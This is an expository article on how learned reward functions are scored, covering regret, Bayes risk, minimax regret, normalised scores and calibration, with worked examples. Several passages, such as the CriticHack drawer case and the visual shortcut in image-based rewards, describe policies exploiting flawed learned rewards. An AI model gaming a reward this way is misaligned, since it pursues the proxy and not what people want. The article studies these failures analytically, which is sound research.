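# Evaluation metrics for reward learning: average regret, worst-case regret, Bayes risk and calibration

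## What is scored when a learned reward is evaluated

Reward learning methods use machine learning to infer a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing a system might do, from human data such as demonstrations or comparisons. A system then searches for behaviour that collects as much of that reward as possible. These methods are useful because a good reward function is hard to write by hand. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into heavy freeway traffic. A designer can reward it for matching the speed of the car beside it, but that leaves out keeping a safe distance behind that car and staying clear of the next one, and balancing all of this takes a lot of trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from recordings of real drivers and looks for the reward function that best explains what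 they did. Other methods ask a person to pick the better of two clips of behaviour or two answers from a language model.

A learned reward is a guess about what people want, and an evaluation metric scores that guess. Metrics can rank two methods differently, partly because they don't all score the same object.

### Policies, returns and regret

Most of this work models the world as a Markov decision process. The system is in some state s, takes an action a, and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The move earns a reward R(s, a, s′). A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so it describes completely how the system behaves. The return of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

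J(π; R) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ]

Two reward functions matter here. The true reward R states what the people concerned want. Outside benchmarks nobody has it in writing; inside them, researchers write it down and then hide it from the method. The learned reward R̂ is what the method outputs. (For language models, people usually call it a reward model.) Regret compares what a policy earned with what it could have earned:

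Regret(π; R) = max over all π′ of J(π′; R) − J(π; R)

Both terms use the true reward, and the learned reward affects regret only through the policy π trained on it. A regret of zero means that no policy has a higher return than π under the true reward, and a regret of 5 means that π's return is 5 units below the best achievable.

Human data rarely single out one reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that for common kinds of data several reward functions fit equally well even when the data are infinite. Some methods therefore output a reward posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions after seeing the data D. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the recipe, which is Bayes' theorem:

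P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of each reward function before any data. P(D | R) is the probability that a person who wants R would have given the answers in D. For comparisons, the usual assumption is that a person picks clip 1 over clip 2 with probability exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. If one clip's total is 2 points higher, the person picks it about 88% of the time, and if the totals are equal, the person picks each clip half the time.

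### The reward, the policy and the uncertainty

An evaluator can grade the reward function itself, the policy trained on it, or the uncertainty the method reports in its answer.

Grading the reward function means comparing R̂ with R directly, without first training a policy on R̂. The most common score for reward models is accuracy, the share of answer pairs that R̂ puts in the same order as R. *Reward distances* are more careful measures that give a single number for how far two reward functions differ in the behaviour they favour. One reason to compare rewards directly is that training policies can take too many resources. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores a learned reward by how closely its ranking of whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) matches the true one, because in its environments training any policy is resource-intensive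 and finding an optimal one is infeasible.

Grading the policy means measuring its return or its regret. Arora and Doshi argue for this because the alternatives mislead. Two reward functions can look far apart and produce the same behaviour, or agree nearly everywhere and produce very different behaviour. Counting the states in which the learned policy and the expert choose differently also works poorly, since one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task but barely change the count. They recommend measuring the gap in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, both under the true reward. When the expert is optimal, that gap is a regret. It is also a more forgiving standard than matching the reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders its own measures on this basis, from a weak, regret-like measure that only requires the estimate to identify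 the best action to a strong one that requires the whole reward function to match.

Grading the uncertainty means checking whether the stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. A method is calibrated if, for example, claims it makes with 90% confidence hold about 90% of the time. Calibration doesn't always track the other two grades, since a method with a poor best guess can still state its uncertainty accurately, and one with a good best guess can be wildly overconfident.

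### The train-and-watch test

The usual test of a learned reward scores a policy trained on it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Researchers run the policy in the environment and examine its behavior; on a benchmark, they compute its return under the true reward. The test remains standard practice. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), for example, freezes its learned reward, trains a policy on it with an off-the-shelf algorithm, and reports the mean return over 100 episodes in a physics simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the test is often not an option in medicine or autonomous driving, because it requires letting an untested policy act.

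Training a policy on a learned reward to evaluate it can produce two kinds of error. One is a false negative, in which the learned reward is fine but the training algorithm fails to optimise it, so the evaluator wrongly blames the reward for the bad behaviour. An experiment by Gleave and colleagues gives an unusual example. They trained policies to steer a point around a wall, then did the same in a second maze with the wall moved. In the second maze, policies trained on the true reward averaged a return of −6.59 over nine runs, while policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons averaged −5.04. Judged by these returns alone, the learned reward would rank above the true one. Some of the gap may be due to chance across nine runs, but the true reward's poor result can't be due to an error in the reward.

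This can also happen without chance. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied language models that learn by small steps in whatever direction raises the reward. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to produce, those steps become tiny. They proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a language model arbitrarily slowly, while a far less accurate one with more widely spread scores produces quick progress on the true reward. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. Whether this counts as a false negative depends on what the test is meant to measure. The accurate model better represents what people want, but it is worse for training that particular language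 model on a limited budget. A poor result on the train-and-watch test doesn't show whether the reward model misrepresents what people want or only trains that language model slowly.

A false positive is the more worrying error. Gleave and colleagues explain it with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A above C and C above B. A policy trained on this reward correctly goes to A as long as A is available, so more training runs and episodes won't reveal the error. If A becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least favourite. If the three states are worth 10, 8 and 0 to the user, regret rises from 0 during testing to 8, even though the learned reward hasn't changed.

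The same paper includes a small grid example in which the mistake is less obvious. The middle row is a safe path under one reward function but runs beside a "cliff" with a 4-point penalty under the other. If every move succeeds, both reward functions lead to the same best route. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for the cliff version takes the top row instead, incurring a penalty of 1 to stay clear of the edge. Observing policies only on the dry floor would therefore never reveal the difference between the two reward functions. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) reports the same problem with rewards that a neural network had learned from images. Policies trained on the learned and the true reward got almost identical returns, yet the learned reward relied on a visual shortcut that would have led to zero true return in a changed environment.

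Many methods train a policy alongside the reward, but an evaluator who wants to know about the reward should measure new policies trained on it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) did this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, freezing the learned reward before training the new policies. In a simulated running task, training the original policy for longer made it better but made the new policies worse. They hypothesise that a skilled policy generates mostly skilled clips for people to compare, so the reward function is trained on little of the clumsy behaviour that new policies start with. Gleave and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap in their first maze. With one inverse reinforcement learning method, the original policy averaged −5.43, close to the −5.19 from training on the true reward, while new policies averaged −27.3.

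### Why rewards have no natural scale

Comparing R̂ with R directly avoids the training step but runs into another problem, which is that very different numbers can mean the same thing. Multiply every reward by 10 and every return goes up tenfold, so the best policy stays the best. A less obvious change is potential shaping. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With a positive scale factor λ as well, the new reward function is

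R′(s, a, s′) = λ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), the second step subtracts γΦ(s₁), and so on down the line, until only −Φ(s₀) survives. Every policy therefore has the return

J(π; R′) = λ J(π; R) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The last term depends on where the system starts and not on what it does, so the order of the policies is unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any change other than shaping and positive rescaling can alter the best policy. A bonus meant to help can therefore have unintended effects if it is not of the potential form. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the result, mentions a simulated bicycle that rode in circles under such a bonus.

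Ordinary numerical distance is therefore a bad way to compare reward functions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that R and a large multiple of R are far apart but rank all policies identically, while a tiny multiple of R and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

Potential shaping doesn't affect regret, because −E[Φ(s₀)] appears in both terms of the subtraction and cancels. The scale λ does affect it, so doubling the reward doubles the regret, and a regret of 5 can't be interpreted without a unit. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues divide regret by the difference between the best and worst policies' returns. The data often don't determine the scale. Even a complete record of someone's choices between gambles over trajectories leaves it open, as the 2022 work on partial identifiability showed. Noisy comparisons do carry information about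 the size of differences, but only because the noise model assumes how often people make mistakes at each size of difference, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred scale will be wrong too.

### Deployment shift and optimisation shift

A learned reward can look right in testing and fail later for two separate reasons. One is deployment shift: the situations in use differ from those in training or testing. State A becomes unreachable, or the floor gets slippery. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed how little change this can take. Suppose that an action leads to one of two states with equal odds, and that the data pin down only its average reward, which is 5. A reward function that pays 5 in both states fits, and so does one that pays 10 in one and 0 in the other. Now let the odds move to 90–10. The first still averages 5, and the second averages 9 or 1, depending on which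 state became likelier. Their theorem says that, with data of this kind, the learned reward can take *any* average value for the actions whose odds have changed. (It relies on rewards that depend on the state the system ends up in.)

The other reason is optimisation shift, which can happen even if the environment stays the same. Training a policy on the learned reward changes the behaviour that the reward has to score. The evaluator's test data came from an earlier mix of behaviour, and training is meant to move the policy away from that mix towards whatever scores highest.

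*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening with a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The learned reward, which scores camera images, had passed a standard check: a random success outscored a random failure 85% of the time. But in most of those failures the robot fumbled and achieved very little. When the robot had opened the upper drawer by mistake, a success outscored that failure only 54% of the time. Training on the learned reward replaced fumbles with both kinds of drawer-opening. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures about the same. Someone who watched only the success rate would have passed this reward too, so the case is also a false positive for the train-and-watch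 test, even though the environment did not change.

### A shared numerical example

One small example is enough to compare the criteria. Suppose that the human data leave three candidates for the true reward, R1, R2 and R3, and that the reward posterior gives each a probability of one third. Three policies are available. (Their letters have nothing to do with the states A, B and C above.) The returns are:

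| Return | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Policy B | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Policy C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Best available | 10 | 9 | 4 |

Policy A does very well if the true reward is R1 or R2 and earns nothing if it is R3. Policy C earns 4 under all three. Each regret is the best return in the column minus the policy's own return. Under R1 the best return is 10, so policy B has a regret of 10 − 7 = 3 and policy C has a regret of 10 − 4 = 6. Under R2 the best is 9, so their regrets are 3 and 5. Under R3 policy C is the best with 4, so policy A has a regret of 4 and policy B has a regret of 1.

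| Regret | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Policy B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Policy C | 6 | 5 | 0 |

Policy C has the same return under all three reward functions, but its regret ranges from 0 to 6 because regret also depends on the best return possible under each function. The table also relies on the stipulation that the three reward functions share a unit, so that a point under R1 matters as much as a point under R3. Doubling every return in the R3 column would not change how the policies rank under R3, but it would raise policy A's regret there from 4 to 8.

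## Average regret and Bayes risk

The usual way to get one number per policy is to average the entries in its row of the regret table. In the shared example, each reward function has probability one third, so policy A has an average regret of (0 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 1.33. The averages for policies B and C are 2.33 and 3.67. Policy A has the lowest average regret, even though it earns nothing if R3 is the true reward.

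### What the averages run over

A reward learning method m turns human data D into a policy m(D), if we count the training on the learned reward as part of the method. Its regret depends on the task, the true reward R, the data it happens to get, and the random seed, which fixes the chance events in training. Average regret is the expected regret when these vary according to a stated distribution:

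Average regret(m) = E[ Regret(m(D); R) ]

The expectation can cover all four or only one, and published averages differ widely in which they cover. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, averaged over true rewards. They generated random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and drew each state's reward from a normal distribution. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, averaged over demonstrations, using ten training sets of ten trajectories each. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) averages returns over 30 seeds and then over three tasks.

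Computing regret requires knowing the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) studies 52 people whose true rewards are unknown, so it instead averages how well a learned reward predicts their choices. One baseline's prediction error still varied with the seed, from 14.52 to 16.67 over three seeds.

Bayes risk is a term from statistical decision theory, and it requires a prior on true rewards. Let L(R, π) be the loss from following policy π when the true reward is R. Then

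Bayes risk(m) = Σ P(R) × E[ L(R, m(D)) | R ], summed over all R

The inner expectation averages over the data that a person who wants R might produce, and the sum averages over what people might want. If the loss is regret, Bayes risk is one kind of average regret. The loss can also be something else, such as the negative return.

Confusingly, "Bayes risk" also names the smallest value any method can reach. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a set of lecture notes, uses the term both ways in consecutive definitions. In one of its examples, a ball comes from one of two equally likely urns, and a player has to guess which. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls; urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. The loss for a wrong guess is 10 if the ball came from urn 1 and 6 if it came from urn 2. Always guessing urn 1 has a Bayes risk of 3. Guessing urn 1 only when the ball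 is green gives the lowest possible Bayes risk, 2.1, so 2.1 is also called "the Bayes risk" of the problem.

In the shared example, with regret as the loss and A, B and C as the only options, the Bayes risk is 1.33. Better planning can't lower it, because the remaining regret comes from not knowing the true reward. If people told the system the true reward function before it acted, its expected reward would rise by exactly 1.33.

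### Why regret and return give the same ranking

Suppose that one evaluator ranks methods by average regret and another by Bayes risk with minus the return as the loss. If they use the same prior, the same distribution of data and unnormalised returns, they will always agree. The proof takes one line, since the expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations:

Average regret(m) = E[ max over π′ of J(π′; R) ] − E[ J(m(D); R) ]

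The first term is the expected best return, which doesn't depend on the method m. The second term, including its minus sign, is the Bayes risk. Average regret is therefore the Bayes risk plus a constant, so the two metrics rank methods in the same order.

In the shared example, the expected best return is (10 + 9 + 4) / 3 = 7.67. The average returns are 6.33 for A, 5.33 for B and 4 for C, and subtracting each from 7.67 gives back the average regrets of 1.33, 2.33 and 3.67.

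This is convenient because finding the best possible policy is often the hardest part of computing regret, and ranking methods by their averages doesn't require it. The proof also works with a reference policy that isn't optimal, since subtracting the return of any fixed policy shifts every method's score by the same constant. With a weak reference, however, zero no longer means optimal performance, so a method can have negative "regret", and the ranking can change if evaluators divide by the reference policy's return.

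### The prior and the scale

The example assumes equal probabilities, and changing them can change which policy is best even when the policies and the table entries stay the same. Let p be the probability of R3, and split the rest equally between R1 and R2. The average regrets are then 4p for policy A, 3 − 2p for policy B and 5.5 × (1 − p) for policy C. Policy A has the lowest average regret when p is below 1/2, policy B when p is between 1/2 and 5/7, and policy C when p is above 5/7.

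The scale has the same power. Multiplying every reward in R3 by some number k changes no optimal behaviour, but it multiplies the regrets under R3 by k:

| Average regret | R3 as given | R3 × 3 | R3 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 1.33 | 4.00 | 13.33 |
| Policy B | 2.33 | 3.00 | 5.33 |
| Policy C | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

With k = 10, policy C has gone from worst to best. The switches at k = 2 and k = 5 are equivalent to the earlier ones, because multiplying R3 by k has the same effect on the ranking as raising its probability from 1/3 to k / (k + 2), which is 1/2 for k = 2 and 5/7 for k = 5. The average depends only on the product of probability and scale, so an evaluator who argues carefully for a prior but keeps whatever units the software produced has in effect not chosen a prior.

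*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also has to assume a normalisation to prove a bound on regret in a target task. Without it, the expert's behaviour in each source task would not determine a single reward function whose errors the proof could track.

### Normalised scores

Benchmarks usually deal with scale by normalising. They record the return of a random policy and of an expert on each task, and compute

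Score = 100 × (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random)

A score of 0 means no better than random behaviour and 100 means as good as the expert. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) explains that multiplying a task's rewards by a constant does not change the score, because the constant appears in every term and cancels. R3's tenfold scale would therefore no longer matter.

Normalising still involves a choice of weights, because it treats the gap between random and expert play as equally valuable on every task. In *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models*, that gap is 50.68 points on one task and 11.51 on another, so a raw point on the second counts 4.4 times as much. Treating the two gaps as equal is a mistake if one candidate reward describes a mild preference and another describes staying alive.

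The choice of reference policies also affects the ranking. Suppose that random behaviour earns 0 under all three rewards in the shared example, and that the expert earns the best available return. Policy B then has the highest average score, at 70.6, ahead of A at 66.7 and C at 61.5. If random behaviour instead does as badly as the worst of the three policies under each reward, A leads with 66.7, while B drops to 55.0 and C to 33.3, even though the returns of all three policies are unchanged.

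Some benchmarks also clip their scores. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets scores below the random policy's to zero and scores above the expert's to the maximum. This makes the scores easy to read, but a robot that damages the equipment gets the same zero as one that fails harmlessly. Clipping at zero therefore discards the differences that probably matter most to an evaluator worried about rare bad outcomes.

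### A 2026 benchmark that averages regret

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows most of this in one set of results. Its benchmark, RegretBench, tests whether language models ask good questions when a request is ambiguous. It doesn't train a reward function, but as in reward learning, the model has to infer what the user wants. Each request has a list of possible meanings, and a simulated user has one of them in mind. The model can ask up to five questions before it answers. It earns 1 point for settling on the right meaning, and loses points for every token it writes and for useless questions.

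The benchmark averages regret over the possible meanings of a request, weighted equally, and then over requests. This average is a Bayes risk with a uniform prior on what the user wants. The uniform prior is partly justified because the researchers dropped requests with one overwhelmingly likely meaning. Regret is the performance gap to a reference planner that works on a structured version of the same dialogue. The researchers note that this planner isn't the best possible policy for free conversation.

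By the proof above, a model's average reward and average regret should add up to the planner's average reward, which is the same for every model. The sum is between 0.995 and 0.998 for 15 of the 16 model configurations, but 0.897 for K2-V2. That gap is inconsistent with the formulas, so K2-V2's two averages probably cover slightly different sets of dialogues.

The small deviations change which model ranks first. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest reward, 0.6586 against 0.6584 for GPT 4.1, but GPT 4.1 has the lowest regret, 0.3373 against 0.3395. The benchmark also reports a normalised regret, which divides regret by the planner's gain over answering at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on that measure, 0.5625 to 0.5823. These differences are so small that I wouldn't read much into any of them.

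The choice of which users to average over makes a much bigger difference. With cooperative simulated users, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick earn nearly the same average reward, 0.566 and 0.565. With vague users, Llama 4 Maverick is clearly ahead, 0.529 to 0.433.

### Planning on the posterior mean

Average regret is also easy to minimise. Ramachandran and Amir showed that a system with a reward posterior can do so by averaging the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and finding the best policy for the result. This takes one calculation instead of a separate one for every reward function the system considers possible.

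The reason is that return is linear in the reward. Fix the environment's dynamics and a policy π, and let d(s, a, s′) be the expected number of times that π makes each move, with later moves discounted. Then

J(π; R) = Σ d(s, a, s′) × R(s, a, s′)

Since d doesn't depend on R, averaging the return over the posterior only replaces R with its mean, R̄. The expected return of π is therefore J(π; R̄). The policy that maximises it also minimises expected regret, because expected regret is the same constant as before minus expected return.

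They measure a policy's loss separately from each starting state and combine the losses into one number with a norm. They state the theorem for every norm, but the linearity argument in their proof only works when the losses are added up. Suppose there are two starting states, and R1 and R2 are equally likely to be the true reward. The first policy loses 2.9 from one state if R1 is true, and 2.9 from the other if R2 is true. The second policy loses 2.9 from one state and 3 from the other if R1 is true, and nothing if R2 is true. The expected sums are 2.9 and 2.95, so the first policy is slightly better. With the Euclidean norm, the expected losses are 2.9 and 2.09, so the second is much better.

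Two other conditions matter more in practice: the dynamics must be known, and the system must learn nothing more about the reward while it acts. If the dynamics are uncertain too, d varies along with R, and planning in an averaged environment no longer gives the right answer. To see why the second condition matters, suppose that in the shared example the system could give up 1 point of return to find out which reward function is true. Its expected return would be 7.67 − 1 = 6.67, which is higher than policy A's 6.33. But a planner that has already replaced the three reward functions with their mean would never do this, because its model no longer contains any uncertainty about the reward.

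Computing the mean takes work as well. For demonstrations, the usual model of the person is

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q(s, a; R))

where Q is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and α sets how reliably the person picks good actions. The original algorithm wanders through the space of reward functions and collects samples, and has to solve a planning problem along the way to get each Q. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this around. They sample values of Q and work out the reward from those, which is far cheaper.

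### When the policy contradicts the demonstrations

Choi and Kim argue that the posterior mean is the wrong summary because it averages over every reward function with nonzero posterior probability, including infinitely many under which the demonstrated behaviour would be suboptimal. The best policy for the mean can therefore contradict the demonstrations. Choi and Kim propose using the reward function with the highest posterior probability instead.

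The example is a chain of five states. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the leftmost state. The reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 elsewhere. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying to move right is optimal in every state, and the demonstrations follow that policy. Yet the optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses the jump action in the leftmost state and so stays there. The optimal policy for the posterior's peak matches the demonstrations.

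But the contradiction can arise only because the posterior gives some probability to the person having made mistakes. If that probability is right, departing from the demonstrations lowers expected regret. As Choi and Kim point out, the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities. These reward functions form a convex set, so the average of any of them is also in the set. If the posterior contained only reward functions that fit the demonstrations perfectly, their mean would therefore fit the demonstrations too.

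In the example it isn't right, in large part because of the prior. Choi and Kim centre their bell curves on the true values, 0.1 and 1, but also require rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The curves are so wide that cutting them off at these limits moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54. Under the prior, the two ends of the chain therefore have about the same expected reward. If the system stays in place when it tries to move off either end, moving right is optimal everywhere only when the right end is worth at least 3.9 times as much as the left.

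A good policy can differ from the demonstrations even when the person made no mistakes. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) deals with experts who can see things that the system can't. These experts don't need to explore first, so their demonstrations include no exploration, and a system that copies them can fail catastrophically. The proposed method infers a reward posterior, adds a prior on the cost of exploring, and derives a policy that gathers the information it needs.

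In grid environments with known true rewards, Choi and Kim compared the posterior's peak with its mean, using the same prior and the same model of the person. The peak had the lower regret in seven of eight comparisons, for instance 0.45 against 0.54. This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes an exact posterior and a correct model of the person. In the experiments, the mean came from a limited number of samples, and the experts were optimal while the model expected errors. But real applications have those flaws too, so the result is still relevant. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that rules for picking out one reward function may discard the true one. The peak seems the safer choice when demonstrations are nearly perfect and sampling is poor, and the mean when there is real uncertainty about the reward and the model of the person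 is decent.

### When an average is enough

The best argument for judging a system by its average performance comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. His *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about how the system performs over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

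The system makes T decisions, each of which can change the total value by at most ρ, and retraining lags k decisions behind. The goal is for the total value to fall short of what an aligned system would have achieved by at most a constant factor times ρk√T. Ignoring that factor, if ρ = 1 and k = 10, the allowed shortfall is 1,000 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The system may do badly for a while whenever its situation changes, but new data arrive from the new situation, and the loss per decision from adapting becomes negligible in the long run.

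The derivation splits the total shortfall into one term per decision, where each term assumes that all later decisions are good. The sum then grows no faster than √T if the loss function is convex, by standard results on online learning. Neural networks have non-convex loss functions, so Christiano offers only a heuristic argument for them. The derivation also assumes a good training objective, which reward learning has to find. It supports the claim that in low-stakes settings, evaluation can treat a learned reward as good enough if it does well on average in the situations that actually come up.

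Both halves of the condition are necessary. If one decision can destroy something irreplaceable, ρ is enormous and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Retraining won't correct bad decisions if the people supplying new data can't recognise them. Christiano accepts that even a low-stakes world could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that nobody understands. A system that recommends films is probably low-stakes, unlike one that controls a power grid.

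### Rare disasters and wrong models of people

Suppose one policy has a regret of 0.1 in every episode. Another has no regret in most episodes, but in one out of 10,000 it causes a disaster with a regret of 1,000. Both have an average regret of 0.1. Treating them as equal may be fair if people can repair the disaster and learn from it, but a disaster that ends the enterprise leaves no later episodes to average it with.

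Testing makes this worse because a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the dangerous policy appears to have an average regret of zero. A tail average, which covers only the worst share of cases, would in principle distinguish the two policies, but not if the disaster never occurs in the test.

A wrong model of the person causes a different kind of failure, and more data can make it worse. Suppose someone prefers Y to X by 1 point but picks X 70% of the time out of habit. A method allows for two possibilities, that X is better by 1 point or that Y is, and assumes that people choose the better option about 73% of the time. After ten choices, seven of them for X, it gives a 98% probability that X is better. The expected regret of choosing X is then 0.02, but the actual regret is 1. After a hundred choices in the same proportions, the probability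 is nearly 100% and the actual regret is still 1. The calculation is correct given the method's assumptions, so the Bayes risk does not reveal the problem.

### What behaviour can't settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn both what people want and how they make mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

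For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, since a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour regardless. Observing optimal behaviour in more environments reduces ordinary ambiguity about rewards, but it need not reduce the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the planner, because a planner can be defined to fit whatever the observer sees.

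The main result is that giving simpler explanations more probability, as a scientist normally would to rule out such contrived planners, doesn't help. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way, or that they want precisely to take each action they take. Another explanation is that the person wants the opposite of R and reliably does the opposite of what would achieve it. This predicts the same behaviour as the sensible explanation and is almost exactly as simple.

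The reversed explanation is the problematic one for average regret. No behaviour can distinguish R from its negative, so if the two have equal prior probability, their posterior mean is zero everywhere. Every policy then has the same expected return, and planning on the posterior mean gives no guidance.

How much this matters depends on where a designer may get assumptions about people. The simplicity result is partly informal, because the length of a description depends on the language used, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict themselves to "reasonable" languages. They don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge each other irrational and often agree, so they must share assumptions that a designer could build in. But a Bayes risk computed from behaviour always depends on such an assumption, and observing more behaviour can't confirm it.

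Minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, avoids averages but still requires someone to rule out some reward functions first. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, if every reward function within fixed limits remains possible, every policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function.

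## Worst-case regret and the objections to it

An average needs a prior, and the choice of prior can decide which policy comes out best. Worst-case regret does without one. The evaluator states a set of reward functions that might be true and scores a method m by its regret under the one that suits it least:

Worst-case regret(m) = max over R in the set of E[ Regret(m(D); R) | R ]

The expectation is the inner one from Bayes risk, and its probabilities come from the model of the person, not from a prior on what people want. A fixed policy does not depend on the data, so its worst-case regret is the largest entry in its row of the regret table, which is 4 for policy A, 3 for policy B and 6 for policy C. Policy B has the smallest worst-case regret, so it is the minimax regret choice among the three.

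Maximin return, an older rule, picks the policy whose lowest return is highest. The lowest returns are 0, 3 and 4, so it picks C. Average regret with equal probabilities picked A, so the three criteria pick three different policies. Statisticians were arguing about this kind of disagreement in the early 1950s.

### Wald's minimax rule

The argument began with Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) described an experimenter who doesn't know which of several probability distributions produces the data. A decision function specifies what to observe, when to stop and what to decide then. Its risk under a given distribution is the expected loss from a wrong final decision plus the expected cost of the observations. A decision function is not worth using if another never has a higher risk and has a lower risk under at least one distribution.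 Wald called the remaining decision functions admissible. There are usually many of them, so the experimenter needs another way to choose among them.

A prior would provide a way to choose between decision functions, but Wald wrote that in many problems nobody can assume that a prior exists, and that even when one does, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. His minimax rule picks the decision function with the lowest maximum risk. He defended it only briefly, saying that it seemed "in general, to be a reasonable solution" when no prior is available. He also had a mathematical motive, because minimax solutions helped him prove theorems about which decision functions are worth considering.

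One of his results is that, under mild conditions, a minimax solution is also the best solution for one particular prior, the *least favourable* one, which makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible. The shared example shows this if regret is the loss and the system may pick its policy at random. Running A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3 gives an expected regret of 2 under each of the three reward functions, which is lower than B's worst case of 3. The least favourable prior gives R3 a probability of 1/2, at which A and B have the same average regret. Someone who minimises worst-case regret here therefore acts as if R3 had an even chance of being true, although there is no evidence for that in the data.

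### Savage's complaint and his repair

Wald stated the minimax rule for losses in general. If the loss is the negative of the return, the rule is to maximize the minimum return (maximin return). The statistician Herman Chernoff recalled, in a passage reproduced in *First, an anecdote about the three classical decision criteria* (2014), that some students at Columbia wondered why Wald was so tentative about the rule. It made sense in a game against an opponent who gains whatever the player loses, but nature is not such an opponent. Taken naively, the rule would recommend suicide to anyone who might otherwise die horribly.

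Leonard Savage, another statistician, made the complaint in print in 1951. Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, quotes him as calling the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and saying that it can make any amount of relevant evidence worthless. The second objection is more damaging. Savage (1972) illustrates it in *Foundations of Statistics*, a later edition of his 1954 book, with the example of a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. If the ladder is defective, no plan can do better than −1, and the only way to guarantee −1 is to replace the ladder whatever the tests show. Any plan that trusts a good test result has some chance of trusting a wrong one, which lowers its expected result with a defective ladder below −1.

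The same thing happens in the shared example. Suppose the system can ask people a question that indicates whether R3 is the true reward, and the answer is wrong 1% of the time. The sensible plan is to run C if the answer points to R3 and A otherwise.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return, always C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Return, follow the answer | 9.94 | 8.95 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Regret, always C | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
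| Regret, follow the answer | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

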